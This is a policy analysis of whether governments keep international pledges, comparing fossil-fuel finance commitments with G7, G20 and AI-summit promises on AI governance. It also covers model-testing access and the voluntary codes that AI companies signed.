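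When the G20 leaders made their promise in Rome, they were mostly writing down decisions the main lenders had already made. South Korea had announced an end to public finance for coal power abroad in April 2021, Japan had accepted the G7 text in June, and President Xi Jinping had told the United Nations in September that China would build no new coal power projects abroad. The G7 text probably required more change, since Japan had held out longest among the members. Solar power was also getting cheaper, and many countries were cancelling coal plants for their own reasons.

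At the 2021 Rome summit, G20 leaders pledged to end international public finance for new unabated coal plants abroad by the end of that year, but they set no date for ending coal power at home.

### The Clean Energy Transition Partnership

A few days after the Rome summit, a wider group of governments and public banks went further. At COP26, the United Nations climate conference in Glasgow, they signed a statement that became the Clean Energy Transition Partnership (CETP). They promised to end international public finance for coal, oil and gas by the end of 2022 and to give clean energy full priority instead. The group has about 40 members, including six G20 countries: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom. The statement allows exceptions "in limited and clearly defined circumstances" consistent with limiting warming to 1.5°C.

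IISD, Oil Change International and Friends of the Earth US, which campaign for such policies, track members' individual loans, guarantees and insurance policies using annual reports, freedom-of-information requests and commercial databases. Jones and colleagues found that the original high-income members provided $4.4 billion for foreign fossil fuel projects in 2024, 71–78% less than their yearly average for 2019–2021. The range is wide because Canada's export credit agency does not disclose how much of its earlier lending was foreign.

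The figure for 2025 was $3.3 billion in the following year's report, according to Exame's *Às vésperas da COP31, países cortam em até 80% financiamento público* (2026). The two years are not strictly comparable because the United States left the partnership in February 2025, and Jones and colleagues had said they would drop it from later counts.

Jones and colleagues count $10.9 billion of finance that members provided in breach of the promise during 2023 and 2024. Italy provided over $3.7 billion of this and the United States $3.2 billion, all of it before President Trump returned to office. Export credit agencies, state bodies that lend or give guarantees so that foreigners can buy from national firms, provided more than $7.4 billion of the total. Their legal task is to promote exports, and their customers include companies that sell turbines and drilling equipment. Eight of Germany's 12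 transactions appear to have had a different purpose, which was to secure liquefied natural gas after Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

The count also depends on the approval stage at which a project is included. Bosshard (2026), in *Export credit agencies are moving away from fossil fuels*, pointed out that Switzerland's export insurer had a clean record for 2025 because it gave no gas project final approval that year. It had given preliminary approval to gas plants in Saudi Arabia, Poland and Côte d'Ivoire, and at least two of them received final approval in 2026. An AI code that counted only public releases would similarly miss models that a company uses internally.

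The evidence that the promise itself changed something is stronger here than for the subsidy pledge. By 2025, ten of 17 high-income members had written rules that fully matched the pledge, and Exame reports 11 of 16 a year later. According to Bosshard, Siemens withdrew a request for Swedish support for gas projects in India and Sierra Leone shortly before the agency was due to decide, presumably because it expected a refusal. But fossil fuel finance also fell in countries whose rules did not fully match the pledge. Jones and colleagues take this as a sign of the partnership's wider influence, though it could equally mean that something else was reducing this finance everywhere. They also warn that a few large projects can change the totals sharply from year to year.

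Members have done less well on the clean energy half of the promise. According to Exame, they increased clean energy finance by 28% from the 2019–2021 average to 2025, while G20 countries outside the partnership increased theirs by 36%. On that comparison, the promise added nothing, unless members would have increased their finance by less without it.

In 2022 the G7 leaders adopted nearly the same promise on fossil fuels, with the same deadline, at Elmau in Germany. The promise let each country define the exceptions and allowed public investment in gas as a temporary response to the energy crisis. It also applied to Japan, which had not joined the partnership. Japan still provided an average of about $4.5 billion a year in fossil fuel finance from 2023 to 2025, according to Common Dreams' *Clean Power Funding Surpasses Fossil Fuels*.

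### The pledges side by side

| Pledge | Precision | Date | Who controls the instrument | Who bears the cost | Outside measurement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7: end inefficient subsidies (2016) | Low: "inefficient" undefined | 2025 | Usually parliaments; sometimes ministers | Fuel users and producers at home | Several totals, no agreed test | Broken |
| $100 billion a year in climate finance (2009) | Exact total, no national shares, loose rules on what counts | 2020 | Parliaments, aid ministries, development banks | Taxpayers, but less for loans | OECD | Kept two years late |
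| Double adaptation finance (2021) | Exact, no national shares | 2025 | As above | As above | OECD | Short in 2024, final result due in 2027 |
| G7 and G20: no public finance for new coal plants abroad (2021) | High | End of 2021 | Governments and their banks | A few exporters | Researchers' databases | Largely kept |
| CETP: no public finance for fossil fuels abroad (2021) | Fairly high, with an exception | End of 2022 | Governments and their banks | Exporters, some gas importers | Campaign groups' database | Large cut, with breaches |
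| G7: same promise (2022) | Fairly high, members define exceptions | End of 2022 | Governments and their banks | Exporters, some gas importers | Campaign groups' database | Uneven: broken by Japan |

The better-kept pledges were often precise and often measured by outsiders, but these features did not guarantee compliance. The G7's 2022 promise was nearly as exact as the partnership's, and the same researchers tracked both, but Japan still broke it. Every pledge in the table had a date, so having one does not explain why some were kept and others were not.

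### Executive control and domestic cost

A plausible explanation for the pattern is that governments keep promises when the executive can act alone and few people at home lose out. A minister can tell an export credit agency to stop insuring coal plants, and the main losers are a few engineering firms. On this account, the subsidy pledge failed because ending a fuel tax break needs a vote in parliament, and the losers may include every farmer who buys diesel.

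Canada is the best case for separating the two parts of this explanation, government control and domestic economic effects, because its export credit agency lends both abroad and at home. The government promised through the partnership to end fossil fuel finance abroad, and Jones and colleagues found a single breach in 2023 and 2024, a loan of $146 million. It also committed to ending domestic fossil fuel finance by the end of 2024 but had not done so when they wrote. Common Dreams puts Canada's total fossil fuel finance at an average of $12.5 billion a year from 2023 to 2025, most of it for domestic projects. Government control cannot explain the difference, because the same state-owned agency does both kinds of lending, but domestic economic effects can, since cutting off a Canadian pipeline company affects Canadian jobs.

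Japan and Italy also show that government control alone is not enough, since their governments own or direct the institutions that broke the pledges. Japan imports most of its energy, and its state bank has a mission to secure resources as well as to support action on climate change. The German government apparently began to break its promise when it became harder to keep. The US executive had less control than it appears, because the law governing the Export-Import Bank forbids the bank to refuse an application solely because of the applicant's industry.

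The climate finance promise is the hardest to reconcile with the hypothesis, because governments eventually kept it even though it needed money from parliaments and cost taxpayers something. Loans and private investment counted toward the total, which made the promise cheaper than it sounds and weakens the objection. But the total also included grants, and no domestic lobby stood to gain from most of them.

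Governments have also broken some easy promises. According to IISD, research on five G20 countries found that they could eliminate 30% to 55% of their fossil fuel subsidy measures immediately with minimal disruption. In Clean Energy Wire, Della Maggiore argues that countries have "full autonomy to act" on subsidies. If both are right, governments could have taken many easy steps towards the subsidy pledge but didn't. A defender of the hypothesis would answer that a subsidy that matters little to the economy can still matter a great deal to the industry that receives it.

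This explanation is reasonable, but it is easy to fit to any outcome afterwards by deciding that a government had much to lose if it broke a pledge and little if it kept one. To test it properly, researchers would have to estimate before the deadline how much each government stood to lose by complying, perhaps from the share of an export agency's business that came from oil and gas, and then check whether those estimates predicted the breaches. Six pledges, several of which concern the same banks, are too few to do more than suggest that what a government stands to lose at home matters more than who signs the order.

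A promise is also easy to reverse when the executive controls it. President Trump took the United States out of the partnership within weeks of taking office. Common Dreams reports that in 2025 the country provided nearly $8 billion for fossil fuel projects and $2.5 million for clean energy. The G7's 2022 promise still applied to the United States but made no visible difference.

### What goes with high scores

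The Research Groups have data on many more than six pledges. Kirton and Rapson analysed 5,407 marks for individual members on 277 G20 commitments to find which features were associated with better marks, controlling for national income and the year. In *AI for global governance*, Rapson and Kirton later fitted a different model to data that included 7,940 G20 marks. They compared a member's chance of complying when each feature was present with its chance when the feature was absent.

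| Feature of a G20 commitment | Difference in score, 2008–2018 | Difference in chance of compliance, 2008–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Ministers met on the same subject | +4.4% | +55% if before the summit, +49% if after |
| Strongly binding verb, such as "pledge" | +12.3% | +37% |
| Specific date | −15.1% | −40% |
| Sum of money | – | −55% |
| Mention of developing countries | −9.5% | – |
| Ten more commitments on the same subject | +2.6% | – |

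The percentages in the last column are probably changes in odds, which this kind of model usually produces, so the effects are smaller than they look. Members fully met 54% of G20 commitments, which is odds of 54 to 46, or 1.17. Raising these odds by 55% gives 1.82, or a probability of about 65%. A ministers' meeting before the summit is therefore associated with a rise in full compliance from 54% to about 65%, and a sum of money with a fall to about 35%.

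Kirton and Rapson think ministers' meetings and binding verbs are the features most likely to cause compliance, and recommend both. Ministers who meet can share information and coordinate policies, and binding verbs may create a sense of urgency. They also caution that the effects may not be causal. Leaders may choose the word "pledge" for things they already intend to do, and call a ministers' meeting on subjects where agreement is close. This would produce the same figures even if the words and meetings had no influence.

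The sample contains at most 277 independent examples of wording, fewer than its size suggests, because twenty members are marked on the same commitment, with the same verb and date. Kirton and Rapson describe no adjustment for this, and without one their tests would make chance patterns look too certain. They find that compliance falls as a summit produces more promises, reaches its lowest point at 236, and then rises, which is hard to explain as anything but chance.

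The finding about dates may not mean that leaders should avoid deadlines, because a deadline may lower scores only by making failure easier to see. The G7's climate commitments average 74% compliance across 103 assessed promises, and those with a one-year or multiyear deadline average 76%, according to G7 France: The Évian Summit's *G7 performance on climate change* (2026). That difference points the other way, but it is too small to support a conclusion. The same article finds climate compliance 10% higher in years when G7 environment ministers met, which agrees with the G20 result.

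The evidence that repeating a pledge improves compliance is weak. Compliance scores tend to be slightly higher when leaders make more commitments on a subject at one summit, but leaders renewed the fossil fuel subsidy pledge for over a decade, and its scores were lower after 2012 than before.

Together, these features explain little of the variation in marks. The first G20 model accounted for about 7% of it. Rapson and Kirton's later models, which included economic conditions and the subject of each commitment, accounted for 7.3% for the G7 and 8.3% for the G20. Rapson and Kirton conclude that much of compliance may depend on unknown factors or chance. A machine-learning version correctly predicted compliance in 86% to 88% of test cases. That is impressive if the test cases came from new commitments. But if the training data included other members' marks for the same commitments, the model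 could partly have learned how analysts had marked each commitment.

### Two theories of why states break promises

"On Compliance", a 1993 article by the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, sets out the managerial view of compliance. The article is about treaties, but its argument extends to political promises. Governments usually intend to keep their agreements because they negotiate ones that suit them, because reconsidering every rule takes a lot of work, and because they feel obliged to comply. When they fail, it is usually because the text is ambiguous, the state lacks money or administrative ability, or conditions change faster than policy can. The remedy is to clarify the rules, publish information, settle disputes and help countries that struggle to comply. Penalties are hard to impose, and governments seldom use them.

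George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 with the enforcement view. States often comply, they argued, because many agreements ask for little more than states would do without them. A deeper agreement offers more to gain from cheating, and so needs a larger penalty to hold. Their argument comes down to a comparison. A government keeps a promise if:

benefit to itself + penalty for breaking it ≥ cost of keeping it

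If a government would lose 10 units of political support by ending a subsidy and gain 4 units of benefit, it would be 6 units worse off. Wording the pledge more clearly would not change that, but a penalty of 6 units for keeping the subsidy would offset the loss.

Climate targets give the enforcement view some support, because most of the countries on track to meet their targets had set shallow ones. The TPI Centre examined 85 countries and found only 13 on course to meet their own targets, according to Sustainability Online. Eight of those 13 are on course only because their 2030 targets allow emissions to keep rising.

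The partnership's breaches allow a rough test of the managerial view. If ambiguity were the main problem, governments and critics should disagree mostly about borderline cases. Canada's agency does dispute one such case, claiming that its loan falls outside the pledge because the pipeline carries Canadian oil and gas and connects to Canadian infrastructure. Finland's agency disputes two, arguing that one project replaced dirtier equipment and that it received the application for the other before the deadline. But these loans and guarantees total $226 million, about 2% of the $10.9 billion. Italy, the United States, Germany and Switzerland account for about 90%, and all four have capable officials. Some may have relied on the loosely worded exception, so ambiguity could explain more than 2%. The 2022 gas shortage also fits the managerial idea of changing conditions, but that idea doesn't explain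 Italy's published policy, which openly permits further fossil fuel finance.

On the other hand, members cut this finance by more than 70% without facing any formal penalty for failing to do so. Anyone who thinks pledges need enforcement to work has to argue that the cuts were easy or would have happened anyway. Both are possible, especially for coal, but neither is obvious for countries with large oil and gas suppliers. Publicity and pressure from campaigners may also act as informal penalties, although Italy, the largest offender, remains a member.

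Courts might eventually give governments a stronger reason to keep their pledges. Jones and colleagues argue that a 2025 advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice increases the legal risk for governments that finance fossil fuels, because it treats fossil fuel subsidies as a possible breach of international law. An advisory opinion does not order any government to stop financing fossil fuels, so the size of the risk depends on how other courts interpret it.

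### Nordhaus's club with a tariff

In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus described what an enforced climate agreement could look like. He started from the problem of free-riding. A country that cuts emissions pays the whole cost but gets only a small share of the worldwide benefit, so each country does best if the others act and it doesn't. Even a clearly drafted voluntary agreement can't remove this temptation.

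Nordhaus proposed a club whose members would each maintain a minimum price on carbon dioxide, for example $25 a tonne, through a tax or a market in permits. Members would penalize countries for staying out by putting a uniform tariff on all imports from them. The G7 and G20 choose their members but require almost nothing of them.

Suppose a country exports $200 billion of goods a year to club members. Joining would raise its energy costs by $4 billion a year, and its own share of the climate benefit is too small to matter, so without a tariff it would stay out. If its exporters bear the whole tariff and sell as much as before, a 1% tariff would cost it $2 billion a year, and it would still stay out. A 3% tariff would cost it $6 billion, so joining would save it $2 billion a year. The break-even tariff is 2%.

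If the club doubles its carbon price, the country must make twice the cuts, and the later ones are more expensive, so the total cost could roughly quadruple to $16 billion. The break-even tariff then rises to 8%. This illustrates the enforcement theorists' point about depth, that a penalty large enough for a modest promise is too small for an ambitious one.

Nordhaus tested the idea in an economic model with 15 regions. Without penalties, the regions did little beyond what each would have done alone. With small tariffs, a large group joined and stayed, though the tariffs were too weak an incentive when the carbon price was high. The model assumes that governments compare national costs and benefits and that outsiders don't start a trade war. Real governments may care more about a steel-producing area than about national income, and trade law would have to change to permit the tariffs.

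The club would add a precise commitment as well as a punishment. The tariff requires a test of which countries are members, so they would have to agree on a carbon price that others could verify. The subsidy pledge has no such test, so a tariff could not enforce it. Enforcement therefore needs the precision that the managerial view recommends, but it also makes that precision harder to negotiate, because governments have more reason to resist a definition that could cost them money.

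The European Union has adopted a weaker measure than Nordhaus's tariff. Since 2026 importers have owed a carbon charge on steel, cement and a few other products, which offsets the advantage of producing them where carbon is cheap. The charge doesn't apply to a country's other exports, so it puts much less pressure on governments to join a climate club. In December 2022 the G7 founded a Climate Club, borrowing the name from Nordhaus's proposal, to cooperate on cleaner industry. It is open to other countries, but it sets no minimum carbon price and imposes no charge on those that stay out.

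## What governments have promised one another on AI, and what they did

G7 leaders made no commitments on AI before their 2018 summit in Charlevoix, Canada. They have made about a hundred since, and governments have made further promises at a separate series of AI summits that began at Bletchley Park, in Britain, in 2023. Governments are responsible for keeping all these promises, as they are for the fossil fuel subsidy pledge, so the Toronto groups can score the G7 and G20 ones in the usual way. Governments have scored much better on AI than on subsidies, but the AI promises that analysts checked also required much less.

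### From managing risks to promoting adoption

In *G7 AI Governance*, Kirton (2025) counted the AI commitments made at each G7 summit. The table shows his counts alongside the commitments that the G7 Research Group has assessed.

| Summit | AI commitments | What the assessed commitment asked for | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlevoix 2018 | 24 | Reskilling programmes for new jobs | 75% |
| Biarritz 2019 | 1 | Sharing AI research and best practices | 100% |
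| United States 2020 | 0 | – | – |
| Cornwall 2021 | 1 | Rallying partners around a common approach | 94% |
| Elmau 2022 | 0 | – | – |
| Hiroshima 2023 | 6 | A working group to discuss generative AI | 100% |
| Apulia 2024 | 25 | Inclusiveness and equal opportunities at work | 94% |
| Kananaskis 2025 | 48 | Help for small firms to adopt AI; use of AI in energy systems | 88% each |

Kirton's total for Kananaskis is 70, but 22 of those commitments concern quantum technology. Excluding them, G7 leaders made 105 AI commitments in eight years. These counts are not exact. Scott's *G7 performance on artificial intelligence, information technology and digitalisation*, from the same research group, counts 23 AI commitments at Charlevoix. It also assigns AI more than 85% of the 33 technology commitments at Apulia, which would be at least 29.

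The leaders lost interest soon after Charlevoix and made only two AI commitments in the next four years. They returned to the subject in Hiroshima, six months after the release of ChatGPT. By then their emphasis was shifting away from AI's risks. Kirton classifies 21 of the 24 Charlevoix commitments (88%) as dealing with those risks, compared with eight of the 47 commitments (17%) in the Kananaskis statement on AI.

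Most of the Kananaskis promises are about getting people to use AI. The leaders promised a network of government experts to spread AI through public services, a blueprint for small firms, exchanges of skilled workers and a work plan on AI and energy. In an annex to its statement, the G7 praised AI's potential to "unlock competitiveness and deliver unprecedented prosperity". Shamir and Khullar (2025), in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, noted that the summit mostly left out the safety of the leading models. They saw the same shift elsewhere that year, as governments competed to get the most value from a quickly improving technology.

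The fall from 88% to 17% exaggerates a real change. Seven of the 24 Charlevoix promises are about training workers or involving women and other groups in AI. Only three of the 24 fall outside Kirton's risk category, so at least four of these seven must be inside it. The other risks covered at Charlevoix were mainly to privacy, data security and fairness. One promise was to encourage industry to improve the digital security of AI through "voluntary codes of conduct", which anticipated the code that the G7 later wrote for AI companies. None of the 24 promises was about the special dangers of the most capable systems, so the leaders at Kananaskis had few promises on frontier safety to abandon.

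G7 leaders made 182 commitments in nine statements at their June 2026 summit in Évian, France, according to *The G7 Evian Summit's Strong Performance* (Kirton, 2026). None of the statements is devoted to AI. The closest is a call for a safer digital space for minors, which contains 14 commitments. Digital subjects had made up 47% of the commitments at the 2025 Kananaskis summit. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) reports that this share fell at Évian, though Bitter thinks the substance of the digital commitments made up for it.

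### What the 92% consists of

Kirton puts G7 members' average compliance with AI commitments at 92%, compared with 78% for all subjects since the summits began. He concludes that what the leaders promise together, "their governments then do back home".

The 92% is the average of four scores, one from each of four summits: (75 + 100 + 94 + 100) ÷ 4 = 92.25. The four promises were these:

- In 2018, to promote reskilling programmes for new jobs and for people at risk of being left out, with particular attention to women.
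- In 2019, to "continue to explore ways to advance our work on AI", by sharing research and best practices and bringing international initiatives together.
- In 2021, to "aim to rally all partners" around an open and human-centric approach, ahead of a meeting of the Global Partnership on AI, a forum that Canada and France had promoted.
- In 2023, to have ministers set up the Hiroshima AI process, a working group that would discuss generative AI by the end of the year.

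None of these promises required a government to make frontier AI safer. The Hiroshima promise comes closest, because the working group later produced the code for companies, but the leaders had promised only to set up the group and hold discussions. A government is very unlikely to break a promise to "continue to explore ways" to do something.

Eight members, counting the European Union, each get a mark for each of the four promises, or 32 marks in all. A score of 75% means that the members' combined score was four points below the maximum, and 94% means it was one point below. The members therefore lost five points in total, four of them on reskilling, the only promise that called for programmes for the public. One promise is too few to establish a pattern, but the result fits the view that compliance is easiest when a promise has little depth.

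The comparison with 78% is also unfair to other subjects, because two of the four AI scores come from years when G7 scores were generally high. The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (Van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) gives overall scores of 90% for Cornwall and 96% for Hiroshima. AI scored four points above the overall score both times.

G7 governments are not especially diligent about technology either. Scott finds average compliance of 74% across 22 assessed digital commitments. Her figure for 2019 is 72%, although that year's promise to explore ways to advance work on AI scored 100%.

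### Four strong actions

The 92% average excludes three newer scores in the table. Including them would lower the average only slightly, to 91% across all seven, and none of the three promises concerns frontier safety either. The rules for the Apulia score show how a vague promise can produce a high mark.

At the 2024 Apulia summit in Italy, G7 leaders promised to steer AI towards "inclusiveness and equal opportunities in the world of work". The *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025) scored each government on its actions in the eleven months to May 2025. A government got +1 for at least four "strong actions", 0 for one to three strong actions or several weak ones, and −1 for less than that or for acting against the promise. It also got −1 if it promoted AI at work without doing anything for inclusiveness.

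Their list of strong actions, which they present as incomplete, includes creating AI jobs, funding research on how AI will change work, teaching children about AI, working with universities, supporting tools that make workplaces more efficient, and leading international summits on AI and work. Attending a meeting or expressing support counts as a weak action. A large government will probably fund some research, run some training and change a school curriculum in any eleven months, so four strong actions is a less demanding standard than it would be if each had to change how employers use AI. The rule counts actions regardless of how many people they reached or whether the government had planned them before the summit.

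Seven members got +1 and France got 0, a partial mark. The average is 7 ÷ 8 = +0.875, which converts to 1.875 ÷ 2 × 100 = 93.75%, or 94% when rounded. France hosted a world summit on AI during the period, but under the rules a single action, however strong, could earn no more than a partial mark.

The American +1 is more surprising. In January 2025, President Trump revoked his predecessor's main executive order on AI, which had sections on supporting workers and on equity and civil rights. Under the scoring rules, cancelling relevant programmes can count as acting against the promise, which would earn −1. Other American programmes may have met the standard, but the rules include no method for weighing four helpful actions against one that undoes earlier work.

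The Research Group could have assessed a more relevant promise from Apulia, where the leaders also committed themselves to "deepening coordination between our respective institutes and offices focused on AI" to work towards a shared understanding of risk management. This is one of the few G7 commitments that bears directly on testing advanced models. The following year would have been an interesting time to assess it, since two of the main institutes changed their names and priorities.

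After Kananaskis, the Research Group assessed two promises specifically about AI. One was to "sustain investments" in programmes that help small and medium-sized firms adopt AI, including access to computing power. Japan and the United States got partial marks for it. The other was to use AI to build secure and affordable energy systems. Japan and the United Kingdom got partial marks for that one. Each promise scored 88% in van Nieuwstadt and Goheen's final report, compared with 80% for the summit as a whole.

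These two scores rise when governments spread AI faster, so "high compliance on AI" here is not evidence that governments made AI safer. The scoring is still reasonable, because the promises were to promote AI.

### The G20's promise to keep talking

The G20 endorsed a set of non-binding AI principles at Osaka in 2019. In New Delhi in 2023 its leaders promised to "promote international cooperation and further discussions on international governance for AI". The *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Interim Compliance Report* (Raina and Batra 2024) scored compliance with this promise at 95% for the first eight months. It rated eighteen members as fully compliant, and Argentina and Mexico as partially compliant.

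A government needed to take some action to promote cooperation and some action to further discussions on governance, and a verbal affirmation could count. In March 2024 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI by consensus, and the analyst for Argentina treated joining that consensus as a strong action to promote cooperation. Every G20 country belongs to the General Assembly, so none could have received −1 if analysts had applied this reasoning to all of them.

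Argentina lost its full mark because the analyst found no strong action on governance. Yet the entry describes a conference Argentina held on AI and digital sovereignty, whose aims included guidelines for regulating AI across South America, which sounds like a discussion of international governance. The rule is so loose that the difference between 95% and 98% depends on how one student reads a conference programme.

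The score does at least show that governments with many other disagreements, including the United States, China and Russia, kept talking about AI, though they had not promised to agree on anything.

### Bletchley, Seoul and Paris

The promises governments made at the AI summits were closer to frontier safety. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of these risks, support an international research network and develop policies suited to their own circumstances. The declaration mentioned tools for safety testing and public bodies with the skills to use them. In a separate statement, leading companies and a smaller group of governments, which did not include China, agreed that states should have a role in testing models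 before release.

Governments kept their promise of shared science, which is the easiest of their promises to check. An international panel chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published an interim report on AI safety in May 2024 and a full one in January 2025. Such a report costs little and does not oblige any government to act on its findings.

Governments also founded testing bodies. Britain announced its AI Safety Institute shortly before the Bletchley summit and the United States announced one during it, so neither decision is good evidence that the summit's declaration changed anything. Japan, Canada and South Korea opened institutes over the next thirteen months. All three had signed the declaration and gave their institutes a similar purpose. They might have opened them anyway, because frontier AI was in the news everywhere, but this is still better evidence of an effect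 than anything the subsidy pledge produced in its first year.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ten governments and the European Union agreed to link AI safety institutes in a network, which first met in San Francisco that November. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union also promised to work on risk thresholds, the levels of danger at which a model would pose severe risks without measures to reduce them. They aimed to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris.

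The G20 never settled what "inefficient" meant in its pledge to phase out inefficient fossil fuel subsidies. The ministers in Seoul saw the equivalent problem for AI and promised to define risk thresholds by a set date. Of all the promises governments have made to one another on AI, this one mattered most for later compliance. If they had agreed that a model crossed a threshold when it could give a certain kind of help with a biological weapon, anyone with access to the model could have tested whether its developer had crossed it.

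The governments missed the deadline, as the statement from the Paris summit in February 2025 contained no thresholds. It was about "inclusive and sustainable" AI and said little about frontier risks. The European Union, the African Union and 62 countries accepted it, according to Kirton, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. In his Paris speech, the American vice-president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation. The British government objected that the text gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

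Refusing to sign does not break a promise and would not lower any compliance score. Britain refused partly because it considered the text weak on security, so its refusal is a poor indicator of how much it cared about the risks.

The two oldest institutes soon changed their names. The British one became the AI Security Institute, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Shamir and Khullar present the changes as part of the turn away from safety. The American name does suggest different priorities, but the British institute has continued to test frontier models.

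### Who may test American models

Britain can found and fund an institute on its own, but it has no major AI developer, so the institute relies on voluntary agreements with companies, most of them American, to test new models before their release. In September 2026, reports emerged that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until it had completed a review. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, the institute said in a letter published that month that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model.

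The American government reversed its position within weeks. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (Reuters, 2026) reported on 12 October that companies could again share their models with the institute. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, then confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He added that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be realistic about how permanent such arrangements are.

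The subsidy pledge did not have this weakness. A government could end its own tax break for oil companies without help from abroad. But Britain can do everything it promised at Bletchley and still have nothing to test, because no text obliges the United States to let the models leave the country.

On 12 June 2026, three days before the G7 summit in Évian, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend two frontier models on national security grounds, and the company shut them down worldwide without notice, according to Bitter. A Reuters article carried by Japan Today, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*, described the order as one to block foreign nationals from the models. The leaders discussed a scheme under which "trusted partners", either countries or companies, could still use them. Access to American models had become a subject of negotiation alongside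 their safety.

### Évian and the French proposal

The heads of several AI companies joined the leaders for a working session on the last day at Évian. Sam Altman of OpenAI urged the governments to make the rules themselves rather than leave them to companies like his.

The G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) contains cautious promises on frontier AI that a few meetings would be enough to keep. In one paragraph, the leaders ask finance ministers and central bank governors to "further discuss" opportunities and risks, including those for the financial sector. They also ask the G7's group of cyber experts to share more information "as appropriate", and encourage dialogue between cybersecurity agencies.

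Bitter gives a more impressive account, in which the leaders also agreed unanimously to "impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI models. Those words come from the G7 call on minors, where the evaluations are meant to measure how AI models and algorithms affect minors' safety. That aim is worthwhile, but it is much narrower than testing whether a model could help an attacker or escape human control.

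President Macron described a bigger plan at his closing press conference, a platform on which democracies would set common standards for frontier models and share what they learned about threats (Macron, 2026, *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*). He said that the leaders had agreed on this and that ministers would finalise it in September. His description shows that the G7 still had no common standards two years after Seoul.

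The ministers did not finalise plans for a high-level group that would test advanced models and share information on risks and incidents. France's digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, told French Senate hearings that she had held two meetings, in September and October, to seek commitments to the group. The United States would not join a statement with the other six countries and asked them to wait for its own assessment, according to UA.News' *US did not support France's initiative on advanced AI safety* (2026), which relays a report by Politico Europe. After the second meeting, on 20 October, France published a summary in its own name that mentioned such a group as something to consider. It planned to try again in December.

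An American official called the proposal vaguely defined and warned of unnecessary bureaucracy. The first complaint may be fair, since the club often uses vague wording. The official also pointed to the Super Intelligence Force, a new American body meant to bring government and industry together on developing models and releasing them safely. It had told developers earlier in October that they must report security incidents. Washington therefore wanted incident reports, but wanted to collect them itself.

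France's failure may never appear in a compliance score, because the Toronto analysts score what is in the summit texts and the platform was mentioned at a press conference. If they choose to score the sentence about finance ministers instead, G7 members could get full marks on frontier AI for the year their main initiative on it stalled.

When the United States opposed the subsidy pledge in 2017, the other G20 members reaffirmed it without the Americans. They lost little, because each could still cut its own subsidies. The other six G7 members could also form a testing group without the United States, but they would need the cooperation of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Those companies are all American, so the US government would at least have to tolerate the group.

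Some governments have gone ahead in smaller or looser groups. In October, Britain and Canada renewed an AI security partnership that covers common standards, information-sharing and possible joint evaluations. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had signed a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models at the United Nations on 21 September, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* (2026). On 9 November, Macron secured support from governments and seven companies for another text, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which starts from a "shared interest and common responsibility" in safe AI.

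The signatories of the Paris Call support better incident reporting and independent evaluations, which should cover malicious use and loss of control. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. She was probably right about what the governments would accept, but this flexibility also means that two signatories can do quite different things and both claim to have kept their word.

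### Washington, Beijing and Miami

The United States has been more willing to make a promise to China. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, it announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The next exchange was due by November. China's statement a day later used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to the Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*.

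This promise resembles the 1908 understanding between the United States and Japan more than a G20 pledge. Several conditions favor compliance. With only two parties, each will notice if the other fails to turn up or to report an incident. Both governments control the officials involved, and neither has to impose burdens on voters or companies at home. But the promise to talk is shallow, and the channel's usefulness depends on which incidents each side chooses to disclose.

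G20 leaders made 195 commitments at their last summit, held in Johannesburg in November 2025 without the American government. Five were on AI, and Kirton considers most of those unambitious. The United States hosts the next summit, in Miami. Kirton gives the dates as 13 and 14 December 2026 and lists technology, energy and the economy as Trump's three priorities for it.

The host writes the first draft, as the United States did for the subsidy pledge in 2009. Given the US position in the talks with France, a promise about AI infrastructure or adoption seems more likely than one about testing. Britain, which has the presidency in 2027, wants to make AI central to its programme and to advance international standards. A British text on testing frontier models would still need the agreement of the United States and China, which have the most models to test.

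## Voluntary codes for AI companies: what they require and how far they are kept

Governments can promise to study frontier AI, but only its developers can test a model before anyone uses it, guard it against theft or decide not to build it. Since 2023, companies have made promises to governments on these matters under four main codes. The Biden administration negotiated the first, the G7 wrote the second, Britain and South Korea secured the third at the Seoul summit, and President Trump signed the fourth with six companies in September 2026. The Toronto analysts do not score companies, so other researchers have had to devise their own tests of compliance.

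### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, seven companies made eight commitments to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Another eight joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to:

- red-team their models, which means attacking them to find dangerous behaviour, and let outsiders do the same
- share information about risks with governments and other companies
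- protect model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a trained model
- reward outsiders who find and report flaws
- label or trace AI-generated sound and images
- publish reports on what their models can and cannot do
- research the risks to society
- develop AI for problems such as climate change and cancer, and help the public understand it

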